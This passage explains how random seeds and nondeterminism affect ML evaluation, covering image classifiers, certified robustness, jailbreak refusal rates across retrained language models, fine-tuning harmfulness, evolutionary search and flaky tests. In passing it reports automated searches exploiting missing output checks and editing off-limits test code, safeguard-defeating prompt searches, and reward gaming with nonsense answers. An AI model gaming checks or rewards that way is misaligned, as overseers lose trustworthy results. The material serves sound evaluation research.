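In a neural network, the seed can determine which of these solutions training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues trained a 50-layer image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pre-trained network 30 times, varying the seed and the distribution of the new initial weights. They tested both groups on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on altered copies of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives accuracy in percent and standard deviations (SD) in percentage points.

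| Test images | 50-layer network, mean | SD | Larger network, mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

Accuracy on pixelated images varies too much across the 50 networks for the finite test set to explain, so some of the networks really are better at recognising these images. If each network made its mistakes independently from image to image, as Jordan found on ordinary test images, 50,000 images would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The measured standard deviation is 13 times as large. A tester could not have identified the better networks from their accuracy on ordinary images, which had little or no correlation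 with accuracy on the altered images.

The better-known explanation for poor performance on unfamiliar data is that a misleading rule works well on the training data. In that case, every run should learn the rule and fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues argue that differences between otherwise identical runs point instead to underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine which rule a network learns. Both explanations probably apply here, because all 50 networks did badly on pixelated images but the seed affected how badly.

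The same thing can happen in medical systems. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random initial weights for fine-tuning. The ten models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, even after allowing for the smaller number of images (p = 0.007). Their evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy varied more than expected for one of the four skin types they examined (p = 0.03), but with four tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

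### Certified robustness

Altered photographs show how a model handles the alterations that a tester thought of. Formal verification covers every possible alteration up to a given size. For a network $f$ and an input $x$, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

In words, the network still chooses the same label if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole range of allowed images. If the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove this property, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the verifier proves the property. This measures stability, not correctness, so a network that gives every image the same label would score 100%.

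In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST digits and ten on Mars Frost, a NASA dataset for telling whether an image of the Martian surface shows frost. They stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars Frost. The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten networks was 0.057 points for MNIST and 0.198 points for Mars Frost. They then ran a verifier on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes per image.

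| Data | $\epsilon$ | SD of certified robustness (points) | Mean certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 22.3 | 81.6% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 28.9 | 54.3% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 20.5 | 22.3% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 6.0 | 77.3% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 5.9 | 62.1% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 11.8 | 39.1% |

At $\epsilon = 0.007$, the standard deviation of certified robustness on MNIST was about 500 times that of accuracy. All ten networks would pass a test requiring at least 99.4% accuracy, but only some would pass one requiring certified robustness on at least half the images.

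The ratio of 500 makes the networks look more different than they are. Between $\epsilon = 0.006$ and $\epsilon = 0.008$, the mean falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001, so a spread of 28.9 points means the networks differ by roughly 0.001, or one seventh, in the size of the change they can withstand. The stopping rule also kept the accuracies close together and may have given the runs different amounts of training. Some of the spread could also come from the verifier, because an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it, even if the network is stable there.

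Ten seeds and 100 images are also small samples. With ten seeds, the true standard deviation on MNIST could plausibly be as low as 20 points, which would still be very large. The Mars Frost results are less clear because, with 100 images, independent variation from image to image could produce a standard deviation of up to about five points. Five of the six values that Le and Cao measured lie between 4.9 and 6.3, and the sixth is 11.8.

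This also affects how to read Le and Cao's test of whether robust seeds stay robust on new images. They split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was 0.97 to 0.99 for MNIST, depending on $\epsilon$, and 0.31 to 0.83 for Mars Frost. They conclude that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new data. But noise from using only 50 images per half would lower the Mars Frost correlations even if the networks really differed. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 also has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. For MNIST, the differences in robustness between seeds clearly persist across images, unlike the accuracy differences that Jordan traced to the finite test set.

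Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Those papers are about methods for making networks more robust, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training. The spread between seeds may be different for those methods, but readers can't check this without repeated runs.

### Refusals after separate pre-training runs

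Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and safety testers measure how often the chatbots comply anyway. Testers usually examine one trained model and attribute the result to its training data and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model from another training run on the same data would fail on the same prompts.

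The study started from 75 published language models with a billion weights each, pre-trained on 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering text) with three seeds per recipe. Each model then went through the same post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Running this stage with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples, produced 150 models. Each model answered every one of the 3,212 harmful test prompts 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

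For each prompt, this gives a failure rate, the share of answers that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues then correlated the failure rates of pairs of models across all the prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, which would lower the correlation even between two identical models. They corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation $r$ by the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates:

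$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

The reliability $\rho$ comes from comparing one half of a model's answers with the other half. For example, if $r$ is 0.78 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.82.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably fail on one model and also on the other | Failure rate on the first model's worst prompts, relative to the first model |
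|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.994 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.919 |

A prompt fails reliably if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time, and the worst prompts are the 10% with the highest failure rates. Changing the pre-training seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations were in the same order for all 25 recipes. Still, a correlation of 0.811 is high, so some prompts are harder to refuse than others for nearly every model, whatever its seed.

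The last column matters for regression testing. Suppose a team lists the prompts on which its current model fails most often, then pre-trains a new model on the same data and tests it on the same prompts. The failure rate on those prompts will fall by about 7% even if the new model is no safer overall, because some of the new model's weaknesses are on prompts outside the list. An old list of failures is therefore a poor basis for approving a retrained model.

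The correlations measure whether models tend to fail on the same prompts and ignore differences in their overall failure rates. If one model fails on three prompts at rates of 10%, 20% and 60%, and another at 20%, 30% and 70%, the correlation is 1, although the second model's average is ten percentage points higher. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed average failure rates separately. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance between models, the base model 32% and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the data recipe's share is 12% to 70%.

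The choice of data affects how often a model fails, but one model per recipe is too few to measure the effect well. In 23.4% of cases, comparing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages. As an estimate of its recipe's average, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

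The automatic judge often missed refusals, so it overestimated the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit of its labels lowered to 27.8%. To check whether these errors had created the main result, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. In their labels, the correlation between models with the same base model was 0.156 higher than between models from different pre-training runs. The judge's labels on the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. The 95% interval for the human figure is wide (0.036 to 0.294) but excludes zero.

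The models also weren't matched for general ability. Allen-Zhu found that models of about this size, trained on the same amount of text, can vary by several points between seeds on benchmarks. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were relatively stable. Some of the variation in failure rates could therefore reflect differences in ability that an ordinary benchmark would detect.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

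Chang and colleagues also pre-trained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, data and code, starting from bit-for-bit identical weights. After post-training, the three models had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 between models with different seeds and 0.985 between models built on the same base model. Fixing the seed therefore raised the correlation by only about 18% of the gap between those two averages.

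The remaining differences came from the GPU computation, which Chang and colleagues had not made deterministic. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet their correlation with each other was only 0.851. Changing the hardware and software from those of the original run had no detectable effect. In short test runs on the same type of GPU, most of the weight tables differed after the first training step. The logged loss, recorded to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26. By the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of models with different seeds.

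This extends Summers and Dinneen's result from image classifiers to a language model's refusals. In their image classifiers, changing one bit had almost the same effect as using new initial weights. Chang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the seed separately. The correlation was 0.822 for models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

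Even the small benefit of sharing the full seed is uncertain. On harmless prompts, the reruns and the original agreed slightly less with one another than models with different seeds did (0.819 compared with 0.851). The experiment covered only one seed of one data recipe, and more repetitions would take a lot of compute, since each rerun took about 745 GPU-hours. Testers can identify a model's safety behaviour only from its saved weights, not from the seed in a configuration file.

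Differences can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that split one pre-training run into branches and gave each a different final portion of text, equal to about 1% of the training up to that point. All branches then received the same post-training. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches refused requests similarly after the first stage of post-training but differently after the next. The branches differed in their data rather than their seeds, but the result suggests that testing a model partway through training is not enough.

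### Harmfulness and bias after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it with several seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two general-purpose collections of instructions, with five seeds for each pairing of model and collection. The collections contained no safety-related questions. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

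Among many combinations of model, data and training length, harmfulness varied most between seeds for a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs, from 0.73 to 0.82. The seed usually has a smaller effect, and some of this nine-point range is noise. If the answers to the 440 requests varied independently, five equally safe models would typically span up to 4.6 points.

Fraser and colleagues' main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. Smaller effects were less consistent across seeds. Making the Llama models' answers more random raised average harmfulness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one fine-tuned model could have concluded that it lowered harmfulness.

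Seeds also affect measured bias. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on the task of identifying which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team also measured how strongly each model's links between occupations and gender correlated with US employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers found between different types of model. It was almost unrelated to accuracy, and models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar values.

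In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question influences the answer. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination.

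Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores averaged over three seeds partly matched the pattern of biases in the original developers' fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Itzhak and colleagues also found that models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. They concluded that biases originate mainly in pre-training. However, they had only one pre-training run of each model, so they could not tell whether the text, the network's design or the seed was responsible. The results for BERT and for refusals suggest that the pre-training seed could be partly responsible.

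Single-seed studies are still common in safety research. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. It covers eight models and 13 datasets, with one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations, because more seeds would have required much more computation. Its uncertainty estimates therefore leave out the variation between fine-tuning runs, as the paper acknowledges.

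### Retraining a model and asking it again

A trained chatbot may refuse a request once and comply the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this in four published models with 7 to 12 billion weights, without training them further. Each model answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

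Larsen varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and the random seed used to choose words. At the highest temperature, five answers to the same prompt received different labels for 12% to 24% of prompts. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to small differences in GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent judging.

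This is sampling noise, and collecting more answers from the same model reduces it. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. But a thousand answers from one model would not show how a retrained model would behave. Fraser and colleagues separated sampling noise from training randomness by testing every model at temperature zero, where the differences between models came from the fine-tuning seed, and at 0.7, where sampling also contributed.

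### From small models to the largest

Chang and colleagues could only test models of up to a billion weights because they needed several pre-training runs on the same data. Commercial chatbots are much larger and go through more extensive safety training. Sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation at all three sizes they tested, by 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for a billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all the models had the same basic design.

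There is some evidence that larger models become more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from the collection that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built from 50 pre-training runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured how much the probabilities for the next token differed between seeds:

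$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$, and the sum is zero if these probabilities are identical for every token. Early in training, the models became more similar as they learned how common each word is. They then became less similar as they began to use context, even though all of them were improving. Later the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest hardly did.

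The trained models agreed less on rare tokens. They differed more on these than they had before training, when they gave every token nearly the same probability. Safety tests often use unusual requests, so models that agree on ordinary text could still disagree on those requests, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test refusals.

Between training runs, the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' larger image classifier varied only a third as much as the smaller network's on pixelated images, but more than twice as much on images with altered contrast. The larger classifier was far more accurate on both kinds of image, so a larger model can be better on average without being more consistent between runs.

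Strong safety training could also reduce the variation simply by lowering failure rates. Chang and colleagues' models failed on roughly 28% of harmful prompts, so their failure rates could differ widely between runs. If every run of a larger model failed on fewer than 1%, the overall rates would differ by less than one percentage point. The runs might still fail on different prompts, but a tester would need many more prompts to find out.

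Repeated pre-training at larger sizes is possible but expensive. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compares ten models with 7 billion weights that differ only in the seed for their initial weights. Each took about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang and colleagues. The comparison used ordinary benchmarks and did not measure refusals. Giving those ten models the same safety training and testing their refusals would extend the evidence to models seven times as large, without repeating the pre-training.

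## Genetic algorithms and swarm methods: evidence from repeated searches

Gradient descent works only if the program can calculate how the loss changes with each weight. Some problems don't allow this, such as choosing the number of layers in a network or rewriting code to run faster. Programmers often tackle these with a search that proposes many candidate solutions, scores them, and builds new candidates from the better ones. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation both work this way and draw random numbers throughout the search.

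### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm stores each candidate in a form that it can cut up and alter, often a string of bits. Suppose that each string has 100 bits, which encode the settings of a neural network. A simple version has six steps:

| Step | What the program does | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial population | Creates 50 strings | Every bit |
| Fitness | Scores each string | None, if the same string always gets the same score |
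| Selection | Draws two strings and keeps the fitter one as a parent, then does the same for a second parent | Which strings it draws |
| Crossover | Cuts both parents at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other | The cut point |
| Mutation | Flips a few of the child's bits | Which bits flip, each with a probability of 1% |
| Replacement | Swaps the old population for 50 children and returns to the fitness step | None |

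If the parents are the short strings 111000 and 010101, a cut after the second bit gives the child 110101, and a cut after the fourth gives 111001. Many versions of the algorithm also copy the best string unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. Over 200 generations, mutation alone requires a million random draws.

### How a particle swarm works

In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate is a particle with a position and a velocity. The position is a list of numbers, such as a network's weights or its learning rate. At each step, the program updates every number in the list as follows:

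$$v' = w v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are the particle's current position and velocity, and $x'$ and $v'$ are the new ones. The best position this particle has found so far is $p$, and the best that any particle in the swarm has found is $g$. The constant $w$ sets how much of the old velocity remains, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly the particle moves towards $p$ and $g$. The program draws new random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 0 and 1 at every update. The starting positions are usually random too.

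Suppose that the swarm is looking for the number 5, and that the error is the squared distance from it. One particle is at 2 with a velocity of −1. Its own best position is 3 (error 4), and the swarm's best is 6 (error 1). With $w = 0.7$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$, two different draws give:

| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | New velocity | New position | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
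| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

After the first draw, neither best position changes. After the second, 5.5 becomes the new $g$, so a single random number has changed the point that every other particle moves towards.

### Differences from gradient training

In a genetic algorithm, random draws create the candidates, and fitness only affects which ones survive. Gradient training also draws random numbers throughout, for batches and dropout, and a one-bit change in the initial weights can alter the result, but the gradient gives each step a direction.

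Both kinds of search can settle early on a poor solution. Suppose all 50 strings in a population have become identical, and any improvement requires flipping four particular bits at once. Crossover can't help, because the parents are the same. Mutation makes exactly that change in about four out of every billion children, so the search would need about five million generations on average. A swarm can get stuck forever if every particle stops at the same point, because $x$, $p$ and $g$ are then equal, $v$ is zero, and the formula keeps giving a velocity of zero.

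A tester often can't tell that a search has stopped short of the best possible score, because nobody knows what that score is. Even a long-standing record may not be the best possible. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports a search that broke ten records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known ways to pack circles into a shape, so a test that treated those records as optimal would have been wrong in all ten cases. Without a repeatable result or a known optimum, a tester has little to compare a single search with.

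### Noisy fitness

When a genetic algorithm tunes a network, a candidate's fitness is usually the accuracy of a network trained with those settings. This accuracy depends on the training seed, which adds to the randomness of the search itself. Suppose all 50 candidates in a generation are equally good, with a mean accuracy of 0.960 and a standard deviation of 0.005 between training runs. The best of them will score about 0.971 by luck, and the algorithm will favour it as a parent. If the program copies this candidate forward with its old score, it can stay at the top for many generations.

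Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes doing this when using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an evaluator scores them. Running four seeds for each evaluation would halve the noise in the fitness score but quadruple the compute. Averaging would not remove the randomness of the search itself, and the paper also recommends running AlphaEvolve several times.

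### What a tester can check exactly

A tester can check much of a search program with ordinary tests. If the tester supplies the random numbers, each operator becomes deterministic. For example, the particle above must move to 5.5 when $r_1$ is 0.4 and $r_2$ is 0.6. Other rules hold whatever the random numbers are. After crossover, each bit of the child must match one of its parents at that position. At a mutation rate of 0 no bit may change, and at a rate of 1 every bit must flip.

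Constraints on valid solutions allow more exact tests. If each string lists the order in which a salesman visits four cities, every child must include each city exactly once. The simple crossover above breaks this rule when it joins the first half of 1234 to the second half of 4321. The result is 1221, which visits cities 1 and 2 twice and skips 3 and 4.

Some operator tests have to be statistical, but they run quickly. At a mutation rate of 1%, a correct program flips about 1,000 of 100,000 bits, with a standard deviation of 31. A program with a bug that doubles the rate would flip about 2,000. This test takes a fraction of a second, whereas detecting the same bug from the quality of the final solutions could take hundreds of searches.

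Separate tests should check the bookkeeping. The program must stay within its evaluation limit, and with elitism and noise-free fitness, the best score must never get worse. López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021), in *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, recommend saving the solutions as well as their scores so that a separate, very simple program can check them. They note that even in the travelling-salesman problem, the correct score can depend on details such as how the program processes the distances.

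These checks matter more in a search than in most software, because a search can find and exploit gaps in its own scoring. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. The search found two different ways to exploit one missing check on the output. The paper therefore advises checking the output's shape, count and permitted values directly instead of relying on the final score. At iteration 1,264 of a long run, the search also altered test code that should have been off limits. The Gemini probes paper reports a similar failure in a search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Some of the prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing answer as a success.

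A search with a fixed seed can serve as a regression test, but it is not always reliable. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that two searches with the same seed can differ if the program stops after a set time, because small changes in speed alter how much searching it does. Stopping after a set number of evaluations avoids this.

They also distinguish four ways of repeating an experiment, which find different problems:

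| Name | Code | Seeds | Problems and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Original | Original | Original |
| Reproducibility | Original | New | Original |
| Replicability | New | New | Original |
| Generalisability | Original or new | New | New |

Repeating a run with new seeds can show that a good result was luck, but it won't reveal a bug that affects every run. Independently written code is more useful for finding such bugs. López-Ibáñez and colleagues cite a bug in one implementation of IBEA, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. The bug spread to many other software packages and may have affected hundreds of published papers. They also suspect that researchers check their code much more carefully when a new method does badly than when it does well, so bugs that inflate results are more likely to survive.

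### Success rates and random search

Exact tests of the parts don't show whether the whole search finds good solutions. To check that, a tester can run the search repeatedly on a problem with a known optimum, such as finding the bit string with the most ones, and count how many runs reach the optimum within a fixed number of evaluations.

Suppose the old version of a program succeeds in 27 of 30 searches and the new version in 21 of 30. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, so even a fall from 90% to 70% could plausibly be chance. If the same rates came from 100 searches per version, the p-value would be below 0.01.

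The test problem also has to be hard enough for a fault in the search to affect the results. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) discuss an award-winning paper that repaired software bugs with genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of bit strings. Each search had 40 candidates and ran for 10 generations. In half of the case study, the search needed no more than 41 evaluations on average, so it typically found the repair in or just after the initial random population. A broken crossover operator would hardly have lowered the success rate on those bugs. Arcuri and Briand recommend comparing every search method with at least random search, to check that it doesn't succeed only because the problem is easy.

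### How researchers evaluated random algorithms

Arcuri and Briand also reviewed 107 full-length papers published in 2009, from a leading software-engineering journal, a leading conference and a small symposium on search methods. Sixteen used randomised algorithms, including all nine from the symposium. Eight of the 16 based at least some of their results on a single run, and only six used 30 or more runs. Five included statistical tests, and none reported a standardised effect size, meaning one that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. Sixteen papers are a small sample, and practice may have changed since 2009.

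Arcuri and Briand recommend at least 1,000 runs of each algorithm on each problem. Researchers who can't do that many should explain why and report how long their experiments took. The number is realistic for a search that takes a second, but not for one that trains a network at every evaluation. With 1,000 runs, almost any two algorithms will show a statistically significant difference, even if it is too small to matter, so Arcuri and Briand also want researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals. They recommend Fisher's exact test for success-or-failure results and the Mann-Whitney test for scores.

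The Mann-Whitney test assesses whether runs of one program tend to score higher than runs of another. Like other rank-based comparisons, it doesn't require normally distributed scores. Suppose three runs of program A score 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95, and three runs of program B score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. Pairing each run of A with each run of B gives nine pairs. The 0.91 is higher than one of B's scores, the 0.93 is higher than two, and the 0.95 is higher than all three. The test statistic, $U$, is the number of pairs in which A scores higher, which is six here.

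Dividing by the number of pairs gives the Vargha-Delaney effect size, 6/9 or about 0.67. It estimates the probability that a run of A beats a run of B, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither tends to score higher. Arcuri and Briand give an equivalent formula that uses ranks:

$$\hat{A}_{12} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{R_1}{m} - \frac{m+1}{2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of runs of A and B, and $R_1$ is the sum of A's ranks when all the scores are sorted in ascending order. In the example, A's ranks are 2, 4 and 6, so $R_1$ is 12 and the formula gives $(4 - 2)/3 \approx 0.67$.

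There are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two programs, and 14 of them are at least as uneven as this one. The p-value is therefore 0.70, so the result is very weak evidence that A is better. Even if A had won all nine pairs, the p-value would have been 2/20, or 0.10, so three runs of each program can never give a significant result at the 5% level with this test. Four runs of each can do so if one program wins every pair. The paper on discarding stored data recommends at least three seeds before claiming that a search has moved to a new family of solutions. Three seeds are better than one but still too few for this test.

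The Mann-Whitney test and the t-test can also disagree, because the t-test compares averages while the Mann-Whitney test uses ranks to compare how often one method beats the other. Suppose each random test input has a 1% chance of exposing a bug, so random testing needs 100 inputs on average, while another method always needs 85. The other method has the better average, but random testing finds the bug sooner in about 57% of runs, because it is often quick and occasionally very slow. A developer paying for computing time would care about the average, so the rank-based result is not always the more useful one.

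### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolutionary methods can also train a network's weights directly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights in this way. At each step, their program makes 30 altered copies of the model by adding random noise to every weight. It scores each copy's answers and then moves the weights towards the copies that did well:

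$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. $Z_n$ is the reward of copy $n$ after subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each copy generates its answers at temperature zero, so random sampling adds no noise to the fitness.

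Testers can still check several parts of the method exactly. To save memory, the program stores only the seed that produced the noise. It adds the noise to the weights, scores the result, then regenerates the same noise from the seed and subtracts it. A tester can compare the weights before and after, though rounding may leave tiny differences. A tester can also check what happens when all 30 copies earn the same reward, for example because they all fail every question. The standard deviation is then zero, and the formula for $Z_n$ divides by it.

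Qiu and colleagues measured consistency by training a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers, with four runs per setting. The reward's standard deviation was 0.004 and 0.008 for the two evolution-strategy settings, and 0.038 to 0.062 for four settings of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The paper reports a ratio of 15.5, which is the largest GRPO figure divided by the smallest evolution-strategy figure, but even the smallest GRPO figure is nearly five times the larger evolution-strategy one. With only four runs per setting, these figures are rough, and the true value behind a measured 0.008 could be as high as about 0.03. The researchers also excluded models that had gamed the reward by answering with nonsense symbols. This happened only with GRPO, so the figures may understate how much its results varied.

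The evolution-strategy runs were less consistent in how far the model's answers moved from the original model's. Across runs, the standard deviation of the average distance, measured by KL divergence, was 26% to 35% of the mean. Testing only the reward would have missed this variation.

Qiu and colleagues suggest, but haven't directly tested, that evolution strategies vary less because they add noise once per copy, while reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word.

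### Program search with language models

In AlphaEvolve-style program search, a language model mutates the programs, which adds randomness that the tester may not control. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight searches with the same seed and initial samples. Their scores still differed on 23 of 120 tasks because the company hosting the language model did not return the same responses each time.

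Repeating a search from the same initial samples can also make its results look more stable than they are. With a smaller search budget, the number of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repetitions from one set of samples, but 2.24 across three fresh sets. When comparing two methods at this budget, the researchers therefore started both from the same sets, so that a lucky set would help both.

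*M$^\star$* (2026) evolves the code that a language-model agent uses to store and retrieve information. Five searches on each of three benchmarks gave standard deviations between 5.7% and 10% of the mean score, and 14 of the 15 searches beat the best existing method. The exception was on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. The searches there averaged 0.421 with a standard deviation of 0.042, while the best existing method scored 0.373. If the scores are roughly normal, a single search would score below that method about 13% of the time.

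Low variation between runs doesn't necessarily mean a search works well. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had a language model rewrite programs in chains of 300 steps, with 30 independent chains for each of four prompts. Chains with the same prompt behaved very consistently, but they visited an average of only 1.7 different program structures with one prompt, compared with 140 with another. A tester who looked only at the spread between runs could mistake this lack of exploration for reliability.

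Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, name run-to-run variance as one of two main obstacles to using program search. They ask the language model for several different programs in one call. On a mathematical problem where lower scores are better, this method averaged 0.3306, with a standard deviation of 0.0029. Asking for a similar number of programs in separate calls averaged 0.3474, with a standard deviation of 0.0043. The gap is about four times the larger standard deviation, so a few runs are enough to detect it. Design choices with smaller effects are much harder to assess. In packing 26 circles into a square, where higher scores are better, two versions of the method averaged 2.6351 and 2.6342, with standard deviations of 0.0017 and 0.0025. By the usual sample-size calculation, detecting a difference that small would take about 90 searches per version.

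Yang and colleagues' main comparison gives the best score from five runs, and they report means and standard deviations separately. The best score is a reasonable measure for someone who wants a dense packing of circles, because a checker can confirm the packing and its score won't drop on new data, as a lucky trained network's accuracy can. It is much less useful for testing whether the search program still works after a code change, because four of the five searches could get worse without changing the best score.

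## Studies of software projects: flaky tests, seeds and assertion bounds

Statistically comparing two program versions takes dozens of runs, which is too slow for tests that developers run after almost every code change. Many machine-learning projects therefore have tests that train a small model once and check one number against an assertion bound. Several research groups have studied how well this works using the projects' bug reports, code and test suites.

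### How developers repair flaky tests

Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, looked for flaky tests in 345 open-source projects. Most of the projects use PyTorch, and the rest use one of three libraries for probabilistic programming, in which a programmer describes a statistical model and the library estimates its unknown values. The researchers searched bug reports and the messages that accompany code changes for words such as "flaky", "fragile" and "brittle". They kept the matches that also mentioned tests, then read them to remove irrelevant ones. This left 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests, in 20 projects.

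The other 325 projects may have flaky tests too, because a keyword search would miss a fix if the developer raised a bound and described the change as "update test".

Dutta and colleagues attribute 45 of the 75 cases to what they call algorithmic non-determinism. This category includes random test data and random sampling from a finished model, but 37 of the 45 cases came from training. Rounding errors and special numerical values caused another five. Twelve had causes that occur in any software, such as network delays.

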